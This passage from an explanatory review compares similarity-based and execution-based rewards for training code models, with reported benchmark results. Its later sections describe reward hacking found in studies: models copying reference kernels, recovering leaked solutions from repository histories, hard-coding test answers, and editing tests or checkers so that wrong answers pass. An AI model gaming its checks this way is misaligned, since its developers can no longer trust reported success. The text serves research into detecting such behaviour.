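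| DPO, BLEU | 52.6 / 66.6 | 48.2 / 65.3 |
| DPO, testbench | 52.4 / 69.0 | 49.3 / 69.5 |

Every PPO run, including the one that used tests, made the model worse on every measure. Wang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, which may have contributed. But a shared cause, such as PPO settings that didn't suit this model, seems more likely, because four very different rewards are unlikely to have been exploited to such a similar degree. The PPO results are therefore weak evidence about which reward is best.

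The same tree reward that helped VeriSeek's model hurt the fine-tuned Qwen model, so VeriSeek's gains don't carry over to every model. The models' starting points may explain the difference. VeriSeek's model produced code that compiled in 76.3% of attempts on VerilogEval before reinforcement learning, while the Qwen model already reached 95.1% on the newer version of that benchmark. If the tree reward mainly teaches valid syntax, the Qwen model had little left to learn from it.

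The DPO runs show clearer differences between the rewards. For single attempts on RTLLM v2, pairs chosen by BLEU did as well as pairs chosen by testbench (52.6% against 52.4%), although BLEU ignores structure and is bad at recognising correct code. With ten attempts, the testbench pairs beat every similarity measure on both benchmarks, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. On VerilogEval v2, all three similarity measures slightly raised the success rate for single attempts but lowered it for ten, by 3.0 to 3.8 points. One would expect this if training towards a single reference made the model's attempts more alike.

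The testbench achieved this with 1,796 pairs, less than half as many as tree similarity and BLEU had. But the comparison covers only one model and reports each result at the best of three sampling temperatures, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence.

### Five rewards on four models

Ouyang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of similarity with other rewards, using Python instead of Verilog. They trained two models that write from left to right (Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder) and two diffusion models (DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder) with GRPO on 1,438 hard problems. The problems were the hard part of a larger dataset, where most attempts fail and denser rewards should be most useful. Each run used one of five rewards:

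- format: 1 if the evaluation program can extract code from the answer;
- syntax: 1 if the code parses;
- similarity: the mixture of tree counts and token n-grams that the running example has already tested;
- static checking: the score out of ten from Pylint, a program that looks for faults in Python code without running it, divided by ten;
- execution: the share of tests passed.

Pylint reports problems such as undefined names and unreachable code, but also unused variables and poor style. It needs no reference and doesn't run the code. It doesn't detect when a program computes the wrong answer, so `return x < 0` and `return x > 0` get the same score.

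The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. HumanEval and MBPP+ consist of short functions, while LiveCodeBench contains newer and more varied problems.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Similarity | Static checking | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval | 88.4 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 70.9 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
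| Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| Seed-Coder, HumanEval | 84.8 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| Seed-Coder, MBPP+ | 71.2 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Seed-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 33.4 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| DiffuCoder, HumanEval | 65.2 | 68.9 | 67.7 | 59.1 |
| DiffuCoder, MBPP+ | 59.0 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 62.7 |
| DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | 13.4 | 7.1 | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Dream-Coder, HumanEval | 70.1 | 64.0 | 73.8 | 68.3 |
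| Dream-Coder, MBPP+ | 65.6 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 17.4 | 18.8 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

Training Qwen2.5-Coder with the similarity reward lowered its HumanEval score, while the execution reward raised it. For Seed-Coder, the similarity reward gave the best MBPP+ score of any reward. For DiffuCoder, it gave the best HumanEval score but nearly halved the LiveCodeBench score.

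The study also covers the original MBPP and a stricter version of HumanEval, which makes 20 comparisons with the untrained models for each reward. The similarity reward raised scores in 9 comparisons, lowered them in 10 and left 1 unchanged. Execution raised 12 and lowered 7, and static checking raised 15 and lowered 5. The format and syntax rewards each raised only 6. The stricter benchmarks reuse the same problems with more tests, so the comparisons overlap and these counts are only a rough guide.

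Static checking beat execution in 12 of the 20 cases and lost in 7. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is the more reliable default for three of the four models. But for Seed-Coder, it never leads by more than two problems on any benchmark, and for Qwen2.5-Coder, it gave the lowest HumanEval score of all five rewards. The evidence for it comes mainly from the two diffusion models.

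Static checking also avoids running code, which is one of the main arguments for rewarding similarity. It takes about as long as computing similarity and doesn't pull the model towards one programmer's solution. On this evidence, a developer who wanted to avoid running code would have little reason to choose similarity for short Python functions.

### How much the differences mean

The untrained Qwen2.5-Coder solved 145 of HumanEval's 164 problems, the version trained on similarity solved 142, and the version trained on execution solved 150. Both differences from the untrained model could be chance. Even if the untrained and similarity-trained models disagreed on only three problems, all three would favor the same model one time in four by chance, just as three coin tosses would all land the same way. For the five-problem gain from execution, the same calculation gives one time in sixteen.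 The eight-problem gap between similarity and execution is stronger evidence of a difference, but the models may have disagreed on many more than eight problems, which would weaken it.

At its best on MBPP+, Seed-Coder solved 7 more of the 378 problems, and DiffuCoder solved 6 more of the 164 on HumanEval. The study tested so many combinations of rewards, models and benchmarks that a few differences of this size would appear even if no reward had any effect.

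DiffuCoder's drop on LiveCodeBench, by contrast, is too large to be explained by chance. The trained model solved about 75 of the 1,055 problems, down from about 141 before this training. Even if the two versions had solved no problems in common, which would make the standard error largest, the gap would still be about 4.5 times its standard error.

It is less clear whether similarity was to blame, because Ouyang and colleagues used a single fixed random seed and did not repeat the runs. In the evaluation, the models always chose the most probable next token, which makes a given model's score repeatable but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. Their results suggest that it could differ a lot. When they trained Qwen2.5-Coder on easy problems instead of hard ones, the format reward raised its HumanEval score to 91.5%, the same score that the execution reward achieved on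 the hard problems. A reward that only checks whether an answer contains code is very unlikely to have taught the model as much about programming as the tests did. Either a small amount of almost any training helps on this benchmark, or differences of five problems are noise.

HumanEval scores after similarity training also varied with the difficulty of the training problems, but in opposite directions for the two models. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 90.9% after training on easy problems, 89.0% after medium ones and 86.6% after hard ones. This fits the explanation that code resembling the solution is more often wrong when the problem is hard. DiffuCoder's HumanEval scores rose from 59.8% to 62.2% to 68.9%, while its LiveCodeBench scores fell from 12.6% to 11.8% to 7.1%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that training on harder problems made DiffuCoder better at tasks like those in its training data and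 worse at unfamiliar ones. That is possible, but one run at each difficulty level isn't enough to establish it.

These runs were also short. The batch settings for the two left-to-right models amount to about one pass over the 1,438 problems with eight attempts at each, or about 11,500 scored programs. SWE-RL used about 70 times as many. The study therefore tests similarity as a light finishing step and provides little evidence about the effects of optimising it for a long time. Even so, the left-to-right models wrote shorter answers when trained on similarity, which the researchers attribute to the concise reference solutions.

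### Combined and staged rewards

Ouyang and colleagues also trained one model of each type on several rewards added together. With format, execution, syntax and static checking combined, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 87.2% on HumanEval and 30.8% on LiveCodeBench. Adding similarity as a fifth reward raised the HumanEval score to 90.9% (six more problems) and lowered the LiveCodeBench score to 29.7% (about twelve fewer). Execution alone still gave the highest HumanEval score, 91.5%.

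DiffuCoder scored below the untrained model on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, whichever combination of rewards it was trained with. The four-reward combination, which left out similarity, lowered its LiveCodeBench score to 6.5%, below its score with similarity alone. Adding similarity to the four raised the score to 9.6%. Because DiffuCoder also deteriorated under several other rewards, it is harder to blame resemblance for its collapse under the similarity reward. The researchers suggest that diffusion models are more fragile because they write a fixed number of tokens and so can't adapt to a reward by writing longer answers, but they did not test this explanation.

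Introducing the rewards in stages worked better than using all four at once. The model trained first for correct format, then for syntax, then for Pylint's score and finally for passing tests, moving to the next reward once its recent average on the current one passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, DiffuCoder scored 64.6% on HumanEval and 13.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 57.3% and 6.5% when it trained on all four together. The staged scores were close to those from before this training (65.2% and 13.4%). Qwen2.5-Coder improved from 87.2% to 90.2% on HumanEval and stayed about level on LiveCodeBench. Higher thresholds usually gave better results than 0.5.

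A similarity reward arguably fits best in a staged schedule. Training could reward similarity while nearly all of a weak model's programs fail, then switch to rewarding passed tests once some programs pass, before the model has had much chance to favour wrong programs that look right. The study did not test this, because none of its schedules included a similarity reward.

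## How models gain resemblance without solving the task

Someone has to read a model's output to learn how it earned its reward, because benchmark scores only show whether training made the model better or worse. Few researchers have published such readings for models trained on similarity to reference code, so there is little direct evidence of reward hacking in these models. Most documented cases come from models rewarded for passing tests, and one comes from a model that wrote prose. The other examples are predictions based on the reward formulas, and developers have added safeguards against some of them.

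### Leaving the code unchanged

In a repair task, the prompt already contains most of the answer. When the reward compares whole functions, a function that still has a small bug can score almost 1, as Ren and colleagues found for Java. A real attempt at a fix that rewrites a few lines will score less, even if it works. A model could therefore get almost the full reward by returning its input unchanged.

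When similarity is measured on text, comparing patches removes most of this credit, because unchanged code produces an empty patch, which shares no characters with the reference patch. *Nemotron-Cascade* also compares patches but has a model judge their similarity, and the judge may not score an empty patch low. The paper therefore sets the reward for unchanged code to zero. It doesn't describe a model exploiting this gap, so the rule counts as a precaution.

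In some groups, the rule still leaves an incentive to return the code unchanged. Patches that cannot be parsed get −1, so if three of four attempts are unparseable and the fourth changes nothing and gets 0, the mean is −0.75 and the unchanged code gets an advantage of +1.73. The incentive disappears once the model can write valid patches that the judge scores above zero. The rule also doesn't cover a patch that only adds a comment, because the code is no longer identical to the original, so that patch's reward depends entirely on the judge.

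SWE-RL's model learned to edit every file in its prompts, until its developers added files that needed no change. This is the clearest published example of a shortcut under a similarity reward for code, but the prompts caused it more than the reward formula did.

### Adding material that might match

Extra material in a model's output can't lower a recall score, such as subtree recall, and may raise it by chance. A model rewarded for recall might therefore pad its output, but for code this is still a prediction. SeCuRepair's reward includes two recall terms, but its developers did not report any padding.

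Researchers have observed a model that writes critiques gaining resemblance without solving the task. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers to a question, criticise both and pick the better one. Rewarding correct picks wasn't enough, because a model can guess between two options. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique was flawed about a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore added a reward for resembling a human-written critique, using another language model to extract the points in each critique and match them.

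They first scored resemblance by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

Before training, recall had looked like the best choice. The researchers had labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed, and recall over all the human's points, computed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 46 of them correctly. The alternative, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of the model's points that the human also made), and it classified 42 correctly. The difference is small, but the test gave no sign of what would happen in training. The labelled critiques came from models not trained to maximise recall, so almost none of them would have been padded. Developers run the same risk when they choose a code metric by its correlation with test results on ordinary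 model output.

Under F1, the model began to repeat identical critiques late in long training runs, even though F1 should discourage padding because every irrelevant point lowers precision. The similarity reward rose implausibly while the reward for picking the better answer fell. Suppose the human made four points and the model makes one of them plus one irrelevant point. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.33. If the model states its one good point four times and the matching model counts each copy as a new match, precision becomes 4/5, recall becomes 1 and F1 becomes 0.89. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the matching model to check for repetition first. BLEU has guarded against repetition from the start by limiting how many times an n-gram counts.

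Two projects closer to code use reward formulas that penalize extra material. *KASER*, which predicts students' programs, rewards a model for reproducing the errors in a student's code. It divides the number of shared errors by the number that appear in either program, so a model can't score well by writing code that contains every possible error. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for function calls, the structured requests by which a language model operates other software. If the reference contains one call and the model makes that call plus three unnecessary ones, recall would be 1, but the *STAR* score is 1/4. Both penalties are precautions, like the rule for unchanged code.

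Dividing by everything that appears in either program makes padding less profitable, but it doesn't make the ranking right. The padded program from the running example,

```
if x < 0: return True
return x > 0
```

scored 1.0 on subtree recall. It has eight distinct subtrees, including all four of the reference's, so the stricter score is 4/8, or 0.5. Candidate B, `return 0 < x`, shares two subtrees with the reference out of six in total and scores 0.33. The wrong program still wins.

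### Conforming to the reference's style

The two left-to-right models in Ouyang and colleagues' comparison wrote shorter programs after training with a reward for similarity to reference solutions, probably because those solutions were concise. Whether this was reward hacking depends on how the programs' correctness changed.

Seed-Coder's code became shorter but worked about as well as before. Its score on MBPP rose from 85.2% to 86.8%, and it solved one fewer problem on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with extra tests for unusual inputs. This is just a change in style, and some developers would prefer the shorter code.

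Qwen2.5-Coder is harder to judge. A program may be short because it doesn't handle unusual inputs, in which case it would pass the ordinary tests but fail the extra ones. The number of the model's HumanEval solutions that did this rose from 7 before training to 11 after training on similarity. It also rose to 12 after training on the format reward, which uses no reference, so the increase under similarity is weak evidence that brevity caused the failures. The evidence therefore favours learned style over hacking, at least for training runs this short.

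The syntax reward in the same study is a more suspicious case, because even a trivial program can earn it in full. DiffuCoder's HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 49.4% under this reward, and its other four scores fell too. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may be more prone to hacking a narrow, easily satisfied reward. But a falling score doesn't show that the model hacked the reward, and its HumanEval score fell slightly further under two combined rewards that included tests.

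Names are another surface feature that can earn credit. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes a reward for programs in Prolog, a language in which programmers write facts and rules about named relations, called predicates. Half of its similarity score comes from comparing embeddings of the two programs, computed with a small general-purpose model for sentences. The other half comes from comparing the sets of predicate names. Suppose the reference defines a grandparent as a parent of a parent:

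```
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

A program that swaps X and Z on the right-hand side defines a grandchild instead, but it uses the same names. The embeddings would probably be close too, since the two lines contain the same words. Similarity would therefore also rise during training for a model that learned the usual names but got the rules wrong. The rise alone can't confirm that the reward moved the model towards code with the right meaning, although the paper takes it as confirmation. The paper's separate correctness curve is better evidence of whether that happened.

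### Finding the reference

The surest way for a model to produce code that resembles the reference is to find the reference and copy it. All the observed cases of such copying arose under rewards based on running code, but a copied reference would also earn a perfect similarity score.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on a graphics processor. For each task, the model received a reference implementation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and had to write a kernel that computed the same result faster. A correct kernel received a reward of 0.3 plus the reference's running time divided by the kernel's, and an incorrect one received zero.

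In early experiments, smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, often submitted the reference, either copied outright or wrapped in a little other code. The reward encouraged this because a copy is correct and runs about as fast as the original. A copy scores roughly 1.3, while a correct kernel that the model writes itself scores 0.8 if it runs at half the speed of the reference.

GRPO then reinforces the copying. Baronio and colleagues point out that when a model can't write correct kernels, the copies are probably the only answers with a positive reward. The 7-billion-parameter model never learned the task. The team sampled 16 answers per task, so if one is a copy and the other 15 fail, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.87, however large or small its reward.

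The researchers switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, which wrote enough correct kernels to learn from. It still partly used the shortcut, rewriting only the simple operations in a task and leaving the compute-heavy ones to PyTorch. The researchers stopped this by giving zero to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations.

Unlike that project, which deliberately put the reference in the prompt, *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used environments that were supposed to omit the solution. It trained agents on several kinds of task at once, including adding a complete feature to an existing software project, with hidden tests to check the result. Traces of the solution remained in version histories and leftover copies of the code, and models found them and put the recovered code in place. Models did the same when evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, so leaks of this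 kind can inflate benchmark results as well as corrupt training.

In one early run, attempts that used recovered code made up 12.33% of all attempts at the feature tasks but 42.84% of those that earned a reward, so they were about 5.3 times as likely to be rewarded as the others. At most 29% of all attempts could have earned a reward, and at most 16% could have done so without recovered code. The tasks were very hard, and a screening model had failed all eight attempts at 2,566 of the 3,122 it tried. This fits Baronio and colleagues' explanation that hacking appears when a task exceeds a model's ability. Zhang and colleagues then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the tests from tampering.

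Removing leaks doesn't stop models from searching for leaked answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems, and moved on to more specialised searches when simpler ones failed. The models differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

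Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut during reinforcement learning in leaky environments. The experiment can't establish that, because it tested finished models without access to their training. Programmers also have good reasons to consult a project's history, and a model could have picked up that practice from human examples. That explanation fits less well when a model searches for hidden tests or a newer copy of the source, and the MACO-RL figures show that a leaky environment would strongly reinforce such searches.

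A similarity reward would probably make the problem worse by giving models a reason to search for the reference even on tasks they can already solve. When the reward comes from tests, a model that can solve the task gains nothing by finding the reference, because its own solution already gets full marks. Under a similarity reward, that same solution might score 0.6, while the reference would score 1. This remains a prediction, because the models trained mainly on similarity have had little opportunity to search. SWE-RL and VeriSeek trained models that wrote an answer without exploring an environment. Code World Model did work through a command line, but its reward counted similarity only for patches that failed the hidden tests.

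### Remembering the reference

A model may also have seen the reference before, since most reference patches come from public repositories and language models train on public code. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen and colleagues count a patch for a known vulnerability as memorised if it scores above 0.75 on DiffBLEU, their variant of CodeBLEU for patches. Such a score would earn a high reward in training, but in an evaluation it suggests that the model recalled the fix instead of working it out.

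Models received the same 300 vulnerabilities in two settings. In one, the model saw only the vulnerable code and some surrounding definitions. In the other, it worked as an agent with access to the whole repository.

| Model | Above 0.75, given only the local code | Above 0.75, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

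Shen and colleagues suggest that the repository gives a model context that helps it recall the old patch. The resemblance could also arise because an agent can trace the fault and test its repair. This makes it more likely to put the right check in the right place, and there may be few sensible ways to write that check. The researchers validated the threshold by hand and found no false positives, but reading two patches can show only that they are alike, not whether the model remembered one of them. The 25% average is therefore better read as an upper estimate of memorisation than as a count, at least for patches above the threshold.

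To make remembering patches less useful, the researchers moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and changed the surrounding code so that the original patch no longer fitted. One agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the reported crash in 97.3% of the original tasks and 97.2% of the new ones. The two sets contain different vulnerabilities, so the comparison is loose, but the agent evidently did not need to remember a patch to pass that check. Its success rate fell to 59.2% under stricter checks for related crashes and normal behaviour, which suggests that weak checking inflated the original results more than memory did.

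A model trained with a similarity reward on public patches could raise its average similarity by getting better at recalling those patches, which would not help it fix a new bug. SWE-RL provides some evidence against a large effect, because exact copies stayed very rare even in the variant that gave a positive reward only for them. But newer models may remember more, and SWE-RL's main reward would still have given credit for a partly remembered patch.

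### Open exploitation or lost alternatives

A similarity reward can also do harm when every answer is a genuine attempt at the task. Suppose a group contains four correct programs. One scores 0.9 because it resembles the reference, and the other three score 0.6. An execution reward would produce no update from this group, since all four pass. The similarity reward gives the first program an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so training makes three correct programs less likely. No single update adds a bug, but the model gradually loses other ways of solving problems, which it may need when the reference's approach doesn't suit a new task.

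If this happens, repeated attempts should become less useful, because they increasingly fail on the same problems. The results for text similarity in *Nemotron-Cascade* show a slight sign of this. When the model had to choose among files found by search, its average success rate rose by 2.4 points, but the number of issues it solved at least once in four attempts fell by two, out of 500. When it was given the correct files, both measures rose. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, which used a judge, the share of issues solved at least once rose from 55.2% to 57.4%, nearly as much as the average success rate.

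The Verilog experiments that followed VeriSeek give stronger evidence. On VerilogEval v2, preference training on similarity lowered the share of tasks solved within ten attempts, but training on testbench results did not.

Execution rewards can narrow a model's output too. Baronio and colleagues trained a model on single attempts and found that the benefit of extra attempts levelled off sooner than it did for the original model. With 128 attempts per task, the trained model still solved 73% of the tasks, compared with 54% for the original. Narrowing toward programs that run correctly does less harm than narrowing toward one programmer's way of writing them.

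Noise in similarity scores can also damage training, even when the model isn't exploiting the reward. If fifteen attempts score 0.02 and one scores 0.06, that one gets an advantage of +3.87, exactly as much as the lone copied kernel in Baronio and colleagues' example. The difference of 0.04 may be meaningless, but training reinforces the higher-scoring attempt as if it were a clear success. This may be why *Nemotron-Cascade 2* excluded prompts on which every attempt scored low.

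*KASER* tries to preserve variety by adding a reward term equal to 1 minus an attempt's highest CodeBLEU score against any other attempt in its group, so an exact duplicate earns nothing from the term. This suits a model that simulates students, who make many different mistakes. In ordinary programming, the term would reward unusual wrong programs as much as unusual correct ones. Masud and colleagues recommend using execution as the main reward for code generation wherever tests exist, and adding similarity only to make that reward less sparse. Passing the tests would then protect a correct program that differs from the reference, as long as the similarity term is too small to outweigh the test reward.

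For similarity rewards on code, there is better evidence so far that models lose alternative solutions than that they openly exploit the reward, for example by copying the reference or padding answers. However, the measured effects are only a few points and come from a handful of runs. The balance of evidence could change if developers train agents on similarity in environments the agents can search. A reader can find copying or padding in a single transcript, but after a model has lost alternatives, each answer it still gives may look fine. To detect that loss, developers have to sample many programs for the same problems before and after training, and run them.

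## Rewarding behaviour by running tests

Developers who run a model's programs to check the effects of training can also use the results as the reward. This execution reward depends on what a program does, so the program's wording and structure don't affect it directly. Its weak points are the tests, which cover only some inputs and may be wrong or open to tampering.

### From a program to a score

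The trainer computes an execution reward in four steps:

1. It extracts the code from the model's answer and puts it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory and network access. The limits matter because the code may loop forever or delete files.
2. It runs the code on a set of inputs. For a single function, this means calling it with each input. For a patch, it means applying the patch to the project and running the project's test files.
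3. It compares each output with the expected one. Whole numbers must match exactly, while decimal numbers usually get a small tolerance. If a task has several right answers, the trainer needs a checking program that recognises all of them.
4. It turns the results into a number. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. With partial credit, a program that passes k of n tests gets k/n.

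In the running example, the function should return true when x is greater than zero. With the inputs 1, 0 and −1, the results are:

| Input | Expected output | Candidate A, `return x < 0` | Candidate B, `return 0 < x` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true |
| 0 | false | false | false |
| −1 | false | true | false |

B passes all three tests and gets 1 under either scheme. A passes only the test with input 0, so it gets 0 under the all-or-nothing reward and 1/3 with partial credit. In a GRPO group with three copies of A and one of B, both schemes produce the same update, because GRPO rescales the scores and there are only two different scores. Partial credit changes the update only when the wrong programs in a group pass different numbers of tests. Even then it may not help much. Li and colleagues found that partial credit sped up early learning but didn't produce better models.

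The choice of inputs matters more. If 0 were the only test, A and B would both pass. Without the test for 0, `return x >= 0` would pass, but it is wrong for 0. `return x == 1` passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for every other positive number.

Adding random inputs catches `return x == 1` almost immediately. In general, if a program is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is

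(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests, and it takes 459 tests to bring that chance below 1%. If a function should return `x > 0` but returns `x >= 0`, it is wrong only at zero, one of roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit integers, so random tests will almost certainly miss the bug. Programmers therefore add boundary cases such as zero, the empty list and the largest permitted value by hand, but only a proof covers every input.

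### Comparing a program's behaviour with the reference's

Developers run the reference implementation on the chosen inputs and record what it returns as the expected outputs. The model gets no reward for imitating the reference's text. Once the outputs are recorded, the trainer no longer needs the reference, and may never need one if the project comes with its own tests.

In differential testing, the trainer runs the reference and the model's program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Nobody has to write expected outputs, so the trainer can test as many inputs as the computing budget allows. But the reference has to run, which a text comparison doesn't require, and any bugs in it count as correct behaviour.

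A differential test, which compares a program's output with the reference's, can reject a correct program for differing from the reference on an arbitrary choice. Suppose a function should list players with the highest score first, and two players are tied. In Python, sorting with `reverse=True` keeps tied players in their original order, whereas sorting normally and then reversing the list swaps them. If the task doesn't mention ties, both programs are correct, but a test that includes a tie rejects whichever one differs from the reference.

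Property-based testing avoids this problem by checking properties that every correct output must have, instead of checking for particular outputs. The programmer states the properties, and a tool generates many inputs, looking for one whose output violates them. For the list of players, two properties are enough: the output contains exactly the same players as the input, and no player has a lower score than the next one. Both ways of handling ties pass. A program that sorts in the wrong direction fails the second property, and one that always returns an empty list fails the first.

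It is hard to find properties that rule out every wrong program. For the running example, a programmer might reasonably require that the function return false for 0 and that, for any other number x, it return true for exactly one of x and −x. Candidate A satisfies both requirements. It fails a third, that the function must return true for x + 1 whenever it returns true for x, because it returns true for −1 and false for 0.

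### Comparing circuits one signal at a time

Verilog suits differential testing because public collections contain many working designs but few testbenches. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) uses such designs as references. For each one, a tool reads the list of input signals and generates random values for them. A simulator feeds those values to the reference and to five designs the model wrote from the same description. It compares each output signal separately, and a signal counts as correct only if it matches the reference on every set of inputs.

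Suppose a module should output a sum and a flag that signals overflow, and the model gets the sum right but the flag wrong. An all-or-nothing reward would give this design 0. *QiMeng-SALV* looks for another of the model's designs in which the sum is wrong and pairs the two. It uses the syntax tree to find the lines of each design that affect the sum, and applies preference training (DPO) to those lines alone. The model therefore learns from the correct sum without learning the faulty flag. Unlike VeriSeek, which used syntax trees to grade code, *QiMeng-SALV* grades code by simulation and uses the trees only to locate the graded code.

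The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate from 48.3% to 62.6% on RTLLM v1.1 and from 50.4% to 62.0% on RTLLM v2.0. Most of the gain came from checking behaviour at all, since ordinary preference training with only fully correct designs as the preferred ones reached 57.4% and 57.1%. Adding partly correct designs without separating the signals lowered both scores by one or two points. Separating the signals raised them to the final 62.6% and 62.0%.

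The remaining gain of about five points amounts to one or two of the 29 designs on the first benchmark and two or three of the 50 on the second. When the training data contained only partly correct designs, separating the signals made almost no difference. The evidence for comparing behaviour is therefore much stronger than the evidence for comparing it signal by signal.

*QiMeng-SALV* reports that simulating a design took 0.039 seconds on average and parsing it took 0.096 seconds. A structural reward based on syntax trees also has to parse the code, so for modules of this size it saves no time over running them.

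Random inputs can miss faults in circuits, just as they can in software. A digital lock might open for only one 32-bit code. A faulty design that never opens would match the reference on every input except that code, so a comparison on random inputs would almost certainly pass it.

### Wrong patches that pass

Tests for real software miss errors too. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which SWE-RL scored 41.0%. The patches came from three automated systems.

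For each issue, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed it. When the researchers ran all the test files in each project, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests failed. These patches had broken something that existing tests already covered.

To find errors that no existing test covered, the researchers built PatchDiff, a tool for differential testing of patches. It traces which functions lead to the changed code and selects up to ten, preferring the most directly connected. For each function, it prompts a language model with both patches to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

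In one case, SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The human developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The generated patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error message and passed the benchmark's tests. When PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, the human version rejected it and the generated version accepted it.

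A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly incorrect. Many of the others implemented the same idea slightly differently or changed more behaviour than the human patch did, and the issue did not always make clear which behaviour was right. Allowing for both kinds of error, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong and that this inflated the systems' scores by just over six percentage points.

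An 11% error rate is tolerable in a reward if the errors are random, since most passing patches still deserve their score. But the researchers measured that rate on systems that had already been trained, using one patch per issue. Training on the same tests would reinforce any behaviour that passes them, including silencing an error message instead of fixing its cause.

### Correct solutions that fail

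Tests can also be too strict. To address this, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to filter out SWE-bench tasks whose tests were overly specific or unrelated to the issue. The remaining 500 tasks became SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI declared that even this version had lost its value. Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

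An over-strict test lowers scores in a benchmark, but in training it can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a test requires an error message with exact wording that the task never specifies. Of sixteen attempts, fifteen solve the task but fail the test, and one passes because the model remembers the original wording or has read it in the test file. GRPO then strongly reinforces that attempt and makes the fifteen correct solutions less likely.

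Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) provide evidence in *EvilGenie* that agents respond to impossible tests by cheating. For each of 154 hard programming problems, they gave the agent a folder containing the problem, a file for the solution, some of the test cases with their answers, and the script that ran the tests. The agent could read and edit all of it. For nine of the problems, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

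The table shows how often three commercial coding agents wrote the expected answers into their programs, or had those programs read them from the test file. The last column gives the share of "heuristic" solutions, which work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. A typical example searches exhaustively when the input is small and returns 0 when it is large.

| Agent (model) | Hard-coded, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded, 9 ambiguous problems | Heuristic, 145 clear problems |
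|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |

The percentages for ambiguous problems represent only four, three and two cases. Still, the contrast with the clear problems is large for all three agents, which suggests that repairing a bad test may prevent more cheating than watching the agent does, though nine problems are too few to be sure.

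### Hard-coded answers and altered tests

Hard-coding exploits the limited number of test inputs, as `return x == 1` does in the running example. An agent that can edit files has the more powerful option of changing the test. Gemini did this once on a clear problem, although its solution also passed the original script.

*EvilGenie* studied models that had finished training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic game to study how such behaviour arises during training. The model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26, a correct answer is `3 * 7 + 5`. One file contains the problem and a blank for the expression, and a second contains the code that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so instead of solving the problem it can change the target to 15 and answer `3 + 5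 + 7`, or rewrite the check so that it always succeeds.

The training reward depends mainly on whether the returned check succeeds. The researchers separately test the expression against the original problem, which gives them the true reward for every attempt with almost no effort. An attempt is a hack if the returned check succeeds but the expression fails the separate test.

Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, two learned to hack. The other six got better at the game, even though they would have received the same reward for cheating. An exploitable test therefore doesn't always lead to exploitation, at least in runs of this length with models of this size.

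The results changed when the researchers fine-tuned the resistant models on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, a common preparatory step. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, occasionally cheating when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the check. This filtering is standard practice, but it can't remove successful cheats, because they pass too. About 1.2% of the remaining solutions, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

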